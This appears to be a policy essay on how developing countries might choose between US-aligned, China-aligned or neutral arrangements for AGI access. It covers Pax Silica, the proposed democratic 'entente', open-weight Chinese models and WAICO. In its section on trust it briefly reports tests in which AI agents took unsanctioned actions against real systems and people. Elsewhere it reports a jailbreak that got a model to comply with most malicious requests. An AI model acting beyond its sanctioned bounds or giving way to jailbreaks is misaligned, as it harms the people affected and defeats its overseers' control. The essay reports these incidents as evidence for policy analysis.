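# Should Developing Countries Trust Any Superpower with AGI, and Is There a Least-Bad Arrangement?

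## What a country that will not build AGI has to decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. Firms in the United States and China lead the effort to build it, and most other countries lack the money and computing hardware to join them. If AGI is built, those countries will have to live with what the United States or China does with it. Researchers and governments have begun to argue about whether other countries should stay close to one power, avoid depending on either, or join an international arrangement that constrains both. Much of that argument concerns fairly rich countries such as Japan, France and Canada. Developing countries face the same choice with less money and, usually, less to bargain with.

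For the finance minister of such a country, the choice is a budget problem. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the head of the International Monetary Fund told governments to "quickly prepare" their digital infrastructure, labour markets and workers for AI, according to MercoPress' *IMF’s Georgieva at APEC* (2026). The World Bank had already urged low-income economies to seize a "golden opportunity", according to Fitzgerald's August report, *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (2026). But public debt is high across much of the developing world, and the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) warns that governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies and often measure the full cost badly. It sensibly advises them to adopt AI rather than try to buy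 a place in the race, though that usually means using somebody else's AI.

A ministry that picks a supplier for its tax or health software in 2027 may also be deciding whose AGI the country will use ten years later, so the foreign minister has to take part in the choice. In Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In the preceding months, President Xi had offered developing countries open-source AI, help in building their own capabilities and, at a summit in New Delhi, a shared cloud platform.

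A country that waits for experts to agree about AGI may decide too late. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated arrival dates have moved closer quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), doubts about whether far more powerful systems are feasible may clear up only after relations between the great powers are beyond repair, or after somebody has built a system that nobody can control.

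### Who builds it, and who does not

People who argue about AGI often mean different things by it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and measures AI systems with the kinds of tests psychologists use on people. Rendall and colleagues use a higher standard, the most competent humans. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes most of the popular definitions, partly because human thinking is not very general. An economic definition is the most useful for a government, because what matters to a country is whether a machine can do the work its people sell.

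Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It might follow AGI quickly if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, though sceptics argue that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production. Politicians use the word loosely. In Shenzhen, Trump used it for technology that he said was already spreading prosperity around the world.

Outsiders are most alarmed by the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Rendall and colleagues write that a state that gained one through superintelligence could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Anarchy here means that no authority stands above states. Small countries often complain about this arrangement, but it leaves them legally subject to no one. Scholars dispute whether such a lead is possible.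 Some expect rivals to find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat, and others expect spies to wipe out any lead. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the effect on geopolitics depends on the path the technology takes.

The superpowers in this debate are the United States and China because they receive most of the world's new AI computing capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that between 2022 and June 2026 the United States received roughly 72 per cent of it, China 10 per cent and all other countries 18 per cent. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) uses these figures to argue that billions of people deserve a say they do not have, according to Newsroom America's summary, *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026). China is closer to the United States in the number of models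 it produces. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, credits American institutions with 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones with 35, according to Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन?* (2026).

France and Canada come closest to being exceptions. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both firms below the frontier, the class of the most capable models at a given time. It uses the threshold in a Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Africa is nowhere near that threshold, with 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data-centre capacity, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

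A middle power is a state with real wealth or influence that does not lead AI development, such as Japan, India or Brazil. A developing country is a low- or middle-income country. India and Brazil are both, but developing countries also include small island states with far fewer resources. Schwab and colleagues note that scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is. They classify states by their position in the AI economy instead of their wealth, so they include Kenya and Nigeria, whose governments are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers. Still, much of the advice to middle powers is written for countries with chip factories, research budgets or large markets, and a poorer country has to check whether each piece of advice works without them.

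### Three questions inside the word "trust"

To ask whether a country should trust a superpower with AGI is to ask three things at once, and the answers can differ.

A country that will not build AGI has to judge whether the builder can keep its system under control. Control is lost when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. These incidents fell far short of a system that nobody can stop, but they show that developers and testers cannot yet rely on the technology to stay within bounds. Choosing the friendlier superpower does not reduce this risk for a developing country,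 because a superpower's goodwill toward its allies would not restrain a system it no longer controls.

Speeches are weak evidence of whether the builder means well by outsiders. Xi says that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which is what one would expect from the power that is behind. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads*). Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, wants democracies to keep their lead over China, but that leaves open what a country outside the contest would receive.

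A superpower that wishes a poor country no harm can still leave it with nothing, and this may be a greater danger than ill will. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) point out in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that colonial empires, for all their brutality, needed people to work for them. In the worst of the three futures they sketch, an AGI economy needs neither the labour nor the markets of the Global South, and its people pass "from exploitation to irrelevance". They think a milder version is more likely, in which the already advantaged pull further ahead and everyone else slowly loses relevance. Their argument is conceptual, with no forecast behind it, but it gives a minister reason to look beyond a superpower's intentions.

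A country that will not build AGI has to judge whether the builder's promises will outlast a change of government or of interest. Even a sincere promise binds only those who made it, and only while keeping it suits them. In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign access to a leading American model less than two weeks after its developer had widened that access, with no change of government in between. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) opens its advice to governments with this episode.

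Full dependence is justified only if a country can trust that the answer to all three questions is yes. Suppose a minister puts the chance of a yes at 80 per cent for each question, given a yes to any earlier ones. The chance of three yeses is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the 80 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows that a government can feel comfortable about each answer when the chance that all three are yes is only about even.

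It also helps to keep the questions separate because they call for different remedies. Inspectors can check whether a developer controls its AI systems, but they cannot make a government generous. A treaty on sharing the income from AI addresses generosity but does not make the systems safer. The best protection against a broken promise is something the other side cannot easily take back, such as a model that already runs on the country's own computers.

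### Why developing countries are more exposed

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI, that these countries cannot treat AGI as a rich-country concern. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that perform economically valuable tasks at or above human level and pursue long-term goals with little supervision, which is effectively AGI. They expected such systems within five to ten years. Their Global South comprises more than 130 countries and excludes China, Hong Kong, Macau and Singapore.

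They argue that the technology will reach everyone but will do more damage where certain long-standing weaknesses exist. They name five: weak state institutions, economies that depend on labour-intensive export manufacturing, recurring armed conflict, high trust in technology, and cultures that already hold a subordinate place in the world.

Poorer countries have built their place in world trade on cheap labour and natural resources, and the economic risk is that AI could replace some of that labour. Rich-country firms could first use AI to bring home and automate online work they had moved abroad, such as telemarketing and IT services. AI-powered robots could later let them do the same with manual factory work. Poorer countries would lose export income, the countries that own the AI would collect the productivity gains, and governments that already rely on richer states would rely on them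 more.

The World Bank's economists are much more optimistic. Its World Development Report 2026, which Gaurav Nayyar directed and discusses in the podcast episode *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, estimates that AI could automate only about 4.5 percent of jobs in developing economies today, and close to none in many low-income countries, because most people there do manual work. Nayyar sees promise in using AI to make up for shortages of doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials. The estimate seriously weakens claims that mass unemployment is imminent, but it does not quite refute Abungu and colleagues. It covers present jobs and present AI, whereas they fear machines that can do all cognitive work and, with robots, much manual work too. A small share of a country's jobs can also bring in a large share of its foreign earnings.

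Armed conflict is the next risk. AI reduces the casualties and political damage a side risks by starting a war, gives unskilled fighters advanced weapons that need little skill to use, and may one day guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. Abungu and colleagues argue that even poor states and rebel groups could get such arms, because foreign patrons already supply drones to warring sides, as several governments are accused of doing in Sudan, and because prices fall.

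The warning about authoritarian rule is the most persuasive because it has historical precedent. By 1980, about 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military government. Many states in the Global South still have compliant courts, underfunded civil society and largely unenforced data-protection laws. AI makes surveillance cheap. It could also free dictators from relying on soldiers, who sometimes refuse to shoot. A government can therefore use AGI to do serious harm to its own people, whichever superpower supplied the system, and an arrangement that suits the government may not serve its citizens.

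The evidence for the argument about manipulation is weaker. Surveys do find more trust in AI in Brazil, India, China and South Africa than in rich countries, and adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66 per cent in 2020, against a world average of 89. But the paper's claim that this makes people easier to manipulate relies on studies of misinformation, which it extends to AI by analogy. The cultural worry is that models trained mostly on Western text and corrected by people with Western norms will present those norms as the default, and that adjusting the models later with local data has only a superficial effect. The last risk, that a system whose goals diverge from human ones causes mass death or even human extinction, falls on everyone, but the paper calls it particularly unjust for countries that neither built the technology nor stood to gain most from it.

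Abungu and colleagues doubt that domestic rules alone will be enough, since users can get round a national block and the data centres may be in another jurisdiction. They want governments to act while the technology is still in development by appointing expert groups specifically on highly capable AI, addressing its risks in national and regional policy, and forming coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments. These steps are reasonable, but they do not say what the coalitions should ask for, or whether their members should meanwhile align with Washington, Beijing or nobody.

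### Five answers and six tests

The fear behind this choice predates the current generation of AI. In 2018 the investor Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries would have to become vassals of the United States or China in return for help feeding their poor (CNAS, *Vassals vs. Rivals*, 2023). Five main answers have emerged since then.

- Side with the United States and hope that it wins and stays a good patron, a bet that *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* names the "Vassal's Wager" when a country makes it on either superpower.
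- Rely on China, whose companies release many open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download and run) and whose government offers help and institutions to go with them.
- Depend on neither, by pooling resources with other countries and keeping the ability to change suppliers.
- Seek a share in a single international project, one of the forms of co-operation that *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets against a race.
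- Press for inspection, limits or a halt, in the spirit of the October 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes as its starting point and which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.

A government can combine some of these options, and most will. To compare them, it needs to ask the same questions about each, and six questions seem to cover what a developing country has at stake.

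1. What is the worst outcome the arrangement allows, and could the country recover from it? A decade of slow growth is bad. Extinction or permanent subjection is bad in a different way, because no later government can put it right.
2. Does it survive the leader's change of mind? Here one should imagine a new president in Washington or a new line in Beijing, and ask what would still work the next morning.
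3. Can the country leave, and at what price? Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a credible threat to switch suppliers would win better terms from both superpowers. It has a bloc such as India, France and Japan in mind, and a small state acting alone would frighten nobody.
4. What access and income does it bring, and to whom? Lechuga López and Lara expect AI-run systems for credit, insurance and procurement to favour people with verifiable digital records, so that a street trader could lose out in a country whose banks and ministries have every model they want.
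5. What voice does it give? Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its 2024 AI convention, and Schwab and colleagues found no African or South Asian country among them. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.
6. Would the superpowers accept it? Trump's words in Shenzhen count heavily against anything that looks like global regulation today. Such positions can move, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that under certain conditions a moratorium would serve a superpower's own interest.

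The tests conflict. An arrangement that Washington or Beijing would readily sign is likely to leave that government free to change its mind, and the plans that do the most about the worst outcome require the most from the superpowers. No arrangement on offer passes all six tests, so it makes sense to look for the one that fails them least badly.

A government comparing arrangements should give more weight to failures that nobody can undo, provided they are likely enough to matter, than to failures it can fix, such as a poor contract it can renegotiate or a lack of influence it can build up over twenty years. Simply counting how many tests each arrangement passes would miss this difference. Honest ministers will still disagree, because one who thinks AGI is far off will care most about access and income, while one who expects it within ten years will look first at the worst case and at how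 the country could leave the arrangement. Both should apply the same tests to inaction, since a country that makes no decision and lets each ministry buy whatever is cheapest still ends up in an arrangement with somebody, without having negotiated any of the terms.

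## The case for siding with the United States

The United States is the obvious first candidate for a government that wants to choose a side, because it is ahead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, puts the best American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The gap in computing power is much wider. The paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic thinks the American lead could grow to between one and two years if Washington closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped Chinese firms from copying American models.

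A country that must use somebody's AGI has an interest in backing the likely winner, but supporters of the United States put more weight on what kind of country it is. American courts can overrule a president, and voters can remove one. Several American firms compete at the frontier, so a ministry that dislikes OpenAI's prices can buy from Google instead. Anthropic also fears that AI will free dictators from relying on human enforcers. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and to autocrats elsewhere who buy such tools from China. Citizens of countries with weak courts therefore have good reason to care which superpower equips their police.

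There is also a safety argument. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An American government testing centre tried a common jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, on one of DeepSeek's 2025 models. The model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. Neither source is neutral, since Anthropic competes with these companies and lobbies for restrictions on them, and the testing centre is part of the American government. But Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found a similar weakness in a newer Chinese model, and the difference is too large for bias alone to explain.

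In the bad scenario for 2028 in Anthropic's paper, data centres from Huawei and Alibaba spread through the Global South because they are cheap and good enough. A finance minister in Lusaka may wonder why that would be bad. Anthropic's concern is that Beijing would gain influence over those markets, and its remedy is to lock in American infrastructure first. But a buyer should worry about being locked in to any supplier, including an American one.

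### Better for whom?

Americans mostly make these arguments to other Americans. Tomás B., a citizen of neither the United States nor China, took up the question in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025). He assumed, for the sake of argument, that an AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked what his life would be like as a non-citizen under each. He saw no obvious reason to favor either.

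Those who answered him in favour of the United States mostly cited openness and checks on power. The world would probably learn sooner about accidents and reckless decisions in an American project than in a Chinese one, because the Chinese state controls the press. Voters, judges, journalists and non-profit groups could restrain a government project, or anyone who tried to seize power with an early AGI. The United States also has many more researchers working on how to keep AGI under control, although China has some. Because Americans vote every few years, they could change course before anything became permanent.

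On the other side, one participant argued that fifty years of American productivity growth had made the very rich richer while workers' wages stagnated, and expected China to share the proceeds of AGI more fairly. The reply was that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and, when the economy slows, prefers investing in industry to giving households money to spend. His government's treatment of Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong does not suggest much kindness toward people who lack power.

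For a developing country, the argument from openness is the strongest of these, because news of a dangerous accident in California would reach Dhaka as well. The dispute over redistribution is almost no help in choosing a side, because how a state divides wealth among its own citizens is weak evidence of what it would send to Malawi.

Checks and balances fall somewhere in between, since American courts and elections answer to Americans. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposes banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, but accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries. He also wants to stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for mass analysis. These safeguards would protect Americans but do nothing directly for people in a country like Honduras. Hondurans benefit indirectly, because a president who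 cannot seize power at home can still be removed, and a ruler with an AGI who could not be removed would be dangerous to everyone. That is a real advantage over China, though a much smaller one than Americans usually have in mind.

Another participant pointed out that hardly anybody gets to choose between an American AGI and a Chinese one. More often, the realistic choice is whether a Chinese AGI follows an American one after six to twelve months or after three to six. A developing country's support would barely change even that. So a minister has more reason to ask what the country would get in return for its support than which superpower deserves to win.

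### The entente and its critics

In 2024 Amodei proposed an answer he called the "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build more powerful systems quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries that supported its strategy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, even the adversaries would find it better to accept the bargain than to keep fighting. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) likewise urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage in the most capable AI.

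Under the terms in his 2026 essay, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another, defend one another against hostile AI, and help one another through employment crises. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression and adopting safeguards like the ones he wants for Americans. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. For people in countries where the courts obey the president, the standards could matter more than the technology because they would restrain the government, though some governments would stay out for that reason.

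Amodei says little about what poor members would receive. He writes that a co-ordinated approach "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries", and his example is a shared system for approving medicines, which would get new drugs to patients faster. That would be useful, but sharing chips freely only helps countries that can pay for them, and he does not say that every member would have a right to use the best models. He is more definite about countries that stay out, since he wants the disadvantages of doing so to be clear. A developing country could therefore be pressed to join before it knew what membership was worth.

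The physicist Max Tegmark objects, more basically, that nobody can promise to control what the coalition builds. In an arms race, he argues, the winner is better off than the loser. He calls the race to AGI a suicide race because both sides lose if either one finishes, and he thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West races, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. Tegmark wants each superpower to forbid uncontrollable systems at home, out of self-interest, and to build AI tools that people can demonstrably control.

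Supporters of the entente can answer that China might race whatever the West does, and that a permanent dictatorship may be a more likely disaster than a runaway machine. The first answer is serious, but nobody knows whether it is right. The second does not address Tegmark's point, because if control fails, it makes no difference that democrats lost it. Every benefit the coalition offers a developing country therefore depends on keeping control of AGI, a technical problem the coalition has not solved. Staying out would not protect the country from a loss of control, so the objection is not a reason to refuse membership, but it is a reason to expect less from membership and to use whatever voice it brings to ask for slower and safer work.

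There is also a political objection. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay first published in the magazine Current Affairs, criticizes Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like aggression to another, which then arms in response. A small country that joined one camp would reinforce the other camp's fears, but only slightly.

### What the United Arab Emirates gave and got

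A country can make its own deal with Washington today, whatever happens to the coalition. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls this "alignment". A state commits fully to one superpower's AI in exchange for guaranteed access, preferential treatment, security and lower costs. It can get the most advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it. Chatham House thinks alignment can be the most rational option for states that face acute security threats, lack technical capacity or already have close ties to a superpower. Many developing countries meet at least one of these conditions.

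The model case is the United Arab Emirates, the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American programme of giant data centres. The Emirates gave up on full technological independence and contributed capital, energy and a useful location. In return they got a place in the American data-centre system, access to advanced models and heavy investment in infrastructure. Chatham House concludes that the country is dependent but "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

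Even a valued partner has limited influence over Washington. The United States cited only undefined national security concerns for its June order against foreign users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Shortly after it lifted those controls, an assistant foreign minister of the Emirates publicly asked for trusted partners to have a part in such decisions, so that they would not have "something that gets imposed", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. If a state with as much money and energy as the Emirates has to ask, a poorer one should not expect Washington to consult it.

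Chatham House warns that a country that aligns with a superpower has little room to manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities shift, may have to adopt its standards and values, and loses access to the rival's technology and markets. It calls alignment a bet that one superpower will stay both willing and able to provide access for a long time, which is the same idea as the Vassal's Wager.

To limit the damage, it advises governments to sign a bilateral agreement that covers access, control over data and the conditions for suspending the deal. It also advises them to use their strategic assets as leverage when they sign, and to keep enough experts at home so that they can check the foreign systems and leave the deal if necessary. This is good advice, but a country that aligns because it has few engineers will also struggle to find people who can do the checking. The budget for the foreign software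 ought to cover perhaps a few dozen of these experts from the start.

### Pax Silica and the American export drive

The arrangement on offer to most countries is Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of the chips, minerals and infrastructure that AI needs. The South China Morning Post's *Pax Silica* lists the founders as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore, all rich countries, and notes that India and Vietnam are absent.

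Poorer countries joined the US-led Pax Silica coalition in 2026. India joined in February at a summit in New Delhi and signed a separate AI partnership with the United States the same day, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026). The Philippines became the thirteenth signatory and is providing an economic security zone on the island of Luzon. In a description of the zone quoted by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, the US State Department praises the country's central position in the Indo-Pacific, its young and skilled workforce and its alliance with Washington.

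By late June, Pax Silica's members also included Argentina, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The newspaper names 21 members, none of them African or low-income, while Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts 22. A developing country seems to get in by having a large market, useful minerals or a useful location.

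The published terms cover what members must protect in much more detail than what they will receive. In June, 35 countries signed an accompanying declaration on AI that commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That would be awkward for Kenya or Nigeria, given the rules they are drafting.

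Ten members also signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and India was the only developing country among them. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. The declaration calls the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour, and it mentions "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" only in its preamble. It gives no member a right to a chip, a loan or a model. But the signatories plan five working groups, and the one on adopting AI in key sectors might eventually produce something a health ministry could use.

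The declaration uses "super intelligence" throughout where most people would write "AI". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that President Trump signed an order renaming the technology.

Joining Pax Silica does not secure access to the best models either. The European Union joined in June, and about a week later it was still negotiating for access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Axios reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access whenever it sees fit. The government had also made OpenAI release a new model in stages. Competition among American firms protects foreign customers from a greedy supplier, but not from the US government, which has authority over all of those firms.

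Alongside the security club, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promotes exports of the American "stack" of chips, data centres and models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reads Pax Silica as the front end of that effort. The goals of selling AI and building a coalition conflict somewhat. Amodei thinks it a mistake to treat AI mainly as a matter of trade and would offer membership to countries that meet political standards, whereas an exporter mostly wants customers. A developing country with a poor human-rights record would find it easier to buy American AI than to join such a coalition, but it would get only what its contract provides, so the contract terms matter more than public statements about the deal.

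### A plan written for richer countries

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan in 2026 for how middle powers, particularly Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could improve those terms. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States might end up producing about 99 per cent of the world's output. It argues that the United States needs help to stay ahead of China, and that middle powers should provide it on condition that they keep access to the best AI. As a fallback, the plan has a second stage in which the superintelligence itself would refuse to crush other countries.

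Forethought makes a hopeful argument that access might be enough. AI produces economic value only when combined with things like factories, physical labour, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. The makers of general-purpose technologies often keep only a small part of the gains, and competition between AI companies could push prices down further. If so, a large share of the benefit would go to the countries that use AI. The argument works fairly well for a country with copper or good farmland, but less well for one whose main contribution is labour that robots could replace.

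The first step in the plan is to host data centres in return for guaranteed access. Forethought thinks this also benefits the companies by giving them more leverage in disputes with their own government. A country with no chip industry can still offer land, quick permits and above all electricity, while the company provides the money. But data centres employ few people once they are built, and where power cuts are frequent, they compete with hospitals and factories for electricity. The deal is worth making if the country has power to spare and the contract reserves some computing capacity for its own universities and ministries; otherwise, the country mainly gets rent.

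The argument that widespread adoption makes it costly for a company to cut a country off depends on how much the country spends. Suppose a government spends $20 million a year with a company whose revenue is $50 billion. Cutting it off would cost the company 0.04 per cent of its revenue, but might stop the government from collecting taxes. India could make itself expensive to lose, but adoption increases a small country's dependence much faster than its influence. A small country should adopt AI because it is useful, and keep a way of running essential services without that supplier.

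Forethought also suggests investing billions or even trillions in the leading companies once they go public, in exchange for guarantees of access. Few developing countries could afford this, and those with heavy debts should not borrow to try. A modest holding through a pension or sovereign wealth fund makes some sense because, if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of AI companies, the country would recover a little of what its workers lose. It would get no guarantee of access, and it could lose money if the shares are overpriced.

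All three of these steps secure promises from companies, but the US government cut off foreign users in June. Diplomatic support is valuable because it goes to the party that controls access. Poor countries can offer it too, since Malawi's vote at the United Nations counts as much as Japan's. But a vote can offend China, which may be the country's main creditor or customer, and support given in advance earns only gratitude. A government would do better to trade its support piece by piece for immediate benefits, such as computing equipment on its own soil or training for its engineers. It could also limit its support to questions on which it already agrees with Washington.

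The last step is to keep China as a credible alternative, and Forethought regards this as essential to the bargain. Its version of the threat is that middle powers would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. A country that makes neither has nothing to divert. What it can threaten is to buy Chinese, and Anthropic's fear of Huawei data centres across the Global South suggests that Americans would notice if enough countries did so. (The plan goes on to discuss switches that would let allies disable American data centres, and nuclear deterrents, which are beyond almost any developing country.)

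Keeping a Chinese alternative available conflicts with joining a US alliance. Chatham House describes alignment as a full commitment to one side, and Pax Silica's members co-operate to keep sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". A government that accepted these commitments would have to justify inviting Huawei to build its data centre. It can reduce the conflict by reading the terms closely before it signs, refusing any clause that bans Chinese software outright, and running a few Chinese models on work with no military or security value, so that its officials know in advance how well they perform and what switching would cost.

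## The case for relying on China's open models and institutions

A government can start using a Chinese model without signing an agreement. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that a ministry with enough computers can download and run on site. After that, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese or US government can withdraw it. When the United States cut off foreign users of an American model in June, a hospital that relied on a downloaded model would have carried on as usual.

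The best argument for China's offer is that open models require so little trust. A country that rents a model in someone else's data centre needs the owner to stay friendly for as long as the rental lasts, but once it has the file on its own machines, it can keep running the model even if the owner becomes hostile.

Chinese models are also cheap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, compares an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In January 2026 the two scored the same on an index of general ability, but K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A health service that processed ten billion tokens a month would have paid $12,000 for the Chinese model and about $48,000 for the American one. But these prices are for models that run on a company's machines, so a ministry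 that pays them gives up the protection of having its own copy.

Users can also change an open model. Alibaba's Qwen family already handles 119 languages, and outside developers have made more than 200,000 variants of it, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a study for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank. A university in Dakar could train a Qwen model further on Wolof court records without asking Alibaba. Such training may change the model only superficially, as Abungu and colleagues warned about models built on Western text, but it lets local people decide what to correct.

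Beijing also makes a political argument. President Xi promised in Shanghai to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", and *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state website, explains what that means. It argues that the leading powers in the nuclear age often used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts for keeping technology from everyone else, and that they are now doing the same with AI. China says it offers poorer countries a part in drafting the rules. This is propaganda, but the complaint behind it has some basis, as the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention showed.

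### What comes with the download

Kimi K3 is a good test of the offer because it is a strong model. In August 2026, only two of Anthropic's Claude models scored higher on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). A country that downloaded Kimi K3 that month got a model close to the best on sale.

A fully open-source release includes the training data and code as well as the weights (the trained parameters), but Luong notes that most models called open come with the weights alone. An engineer in Nairobi can therefore run such a model, test it and train it further, but cannot find out exactly what it learned from or rebuild it from scratch.

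Running K3 takes expensive hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 1.4 terabytes but usually makes the model less accurate. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, a common type, holds about 1.1 terabytes, so a ministry would need at least two servers for the half-byte version and three for the one-byte version, and more if thousands of officials wanted to use it at once. Each server costs several hundred thousand dollars. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token (the earlier Kimi K2 used 32 billion of its trillion), which reduces computation, but the servers must still hold the whole model in memory.

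Most of the chips suitable for running these models come from Nvidia, whose exports Washington controls, and Huawei makes far fewer. A country may therefore own a Chinese model that nobody can take back and still need American permission to buy the machines to run it. Machines already installed keep working, so this weakness is worst for countries that delay buying them.

Many public services do not need K3. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, the largest takes 35 gigabytes and fits on a single good chip. A clinic that wants help with referral letters could probably manage with that model.

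Downloading K3 also doesn't oblige Moonshot to provide a successor. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs around $200 million, which few developing countries could spend on a model that will be out of date in a year or two. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, analysts whom Reuters interviewed divide power over AI into four layers: chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models, and influence over standards. Open weights give a country access to finished models, and China's new international organisation is supposed to help it influence standards.

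### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping described it as a response to "the call of the Global South". UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in its favour at the conference that opened on 17 July.

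Poor countries are much better represented in the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) than in Pax Silica. The fullest list of its first signatories is in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, from Supercar Blondie, a website that is better known for covering cars. The list includes ten African states, among them Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique and Zambia, alongside larger countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. No G7 or EU member signed, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club*. India also stayed out, and Ludovika, a Hungarian university's site, suggests that Pakistan's membership was one reason.

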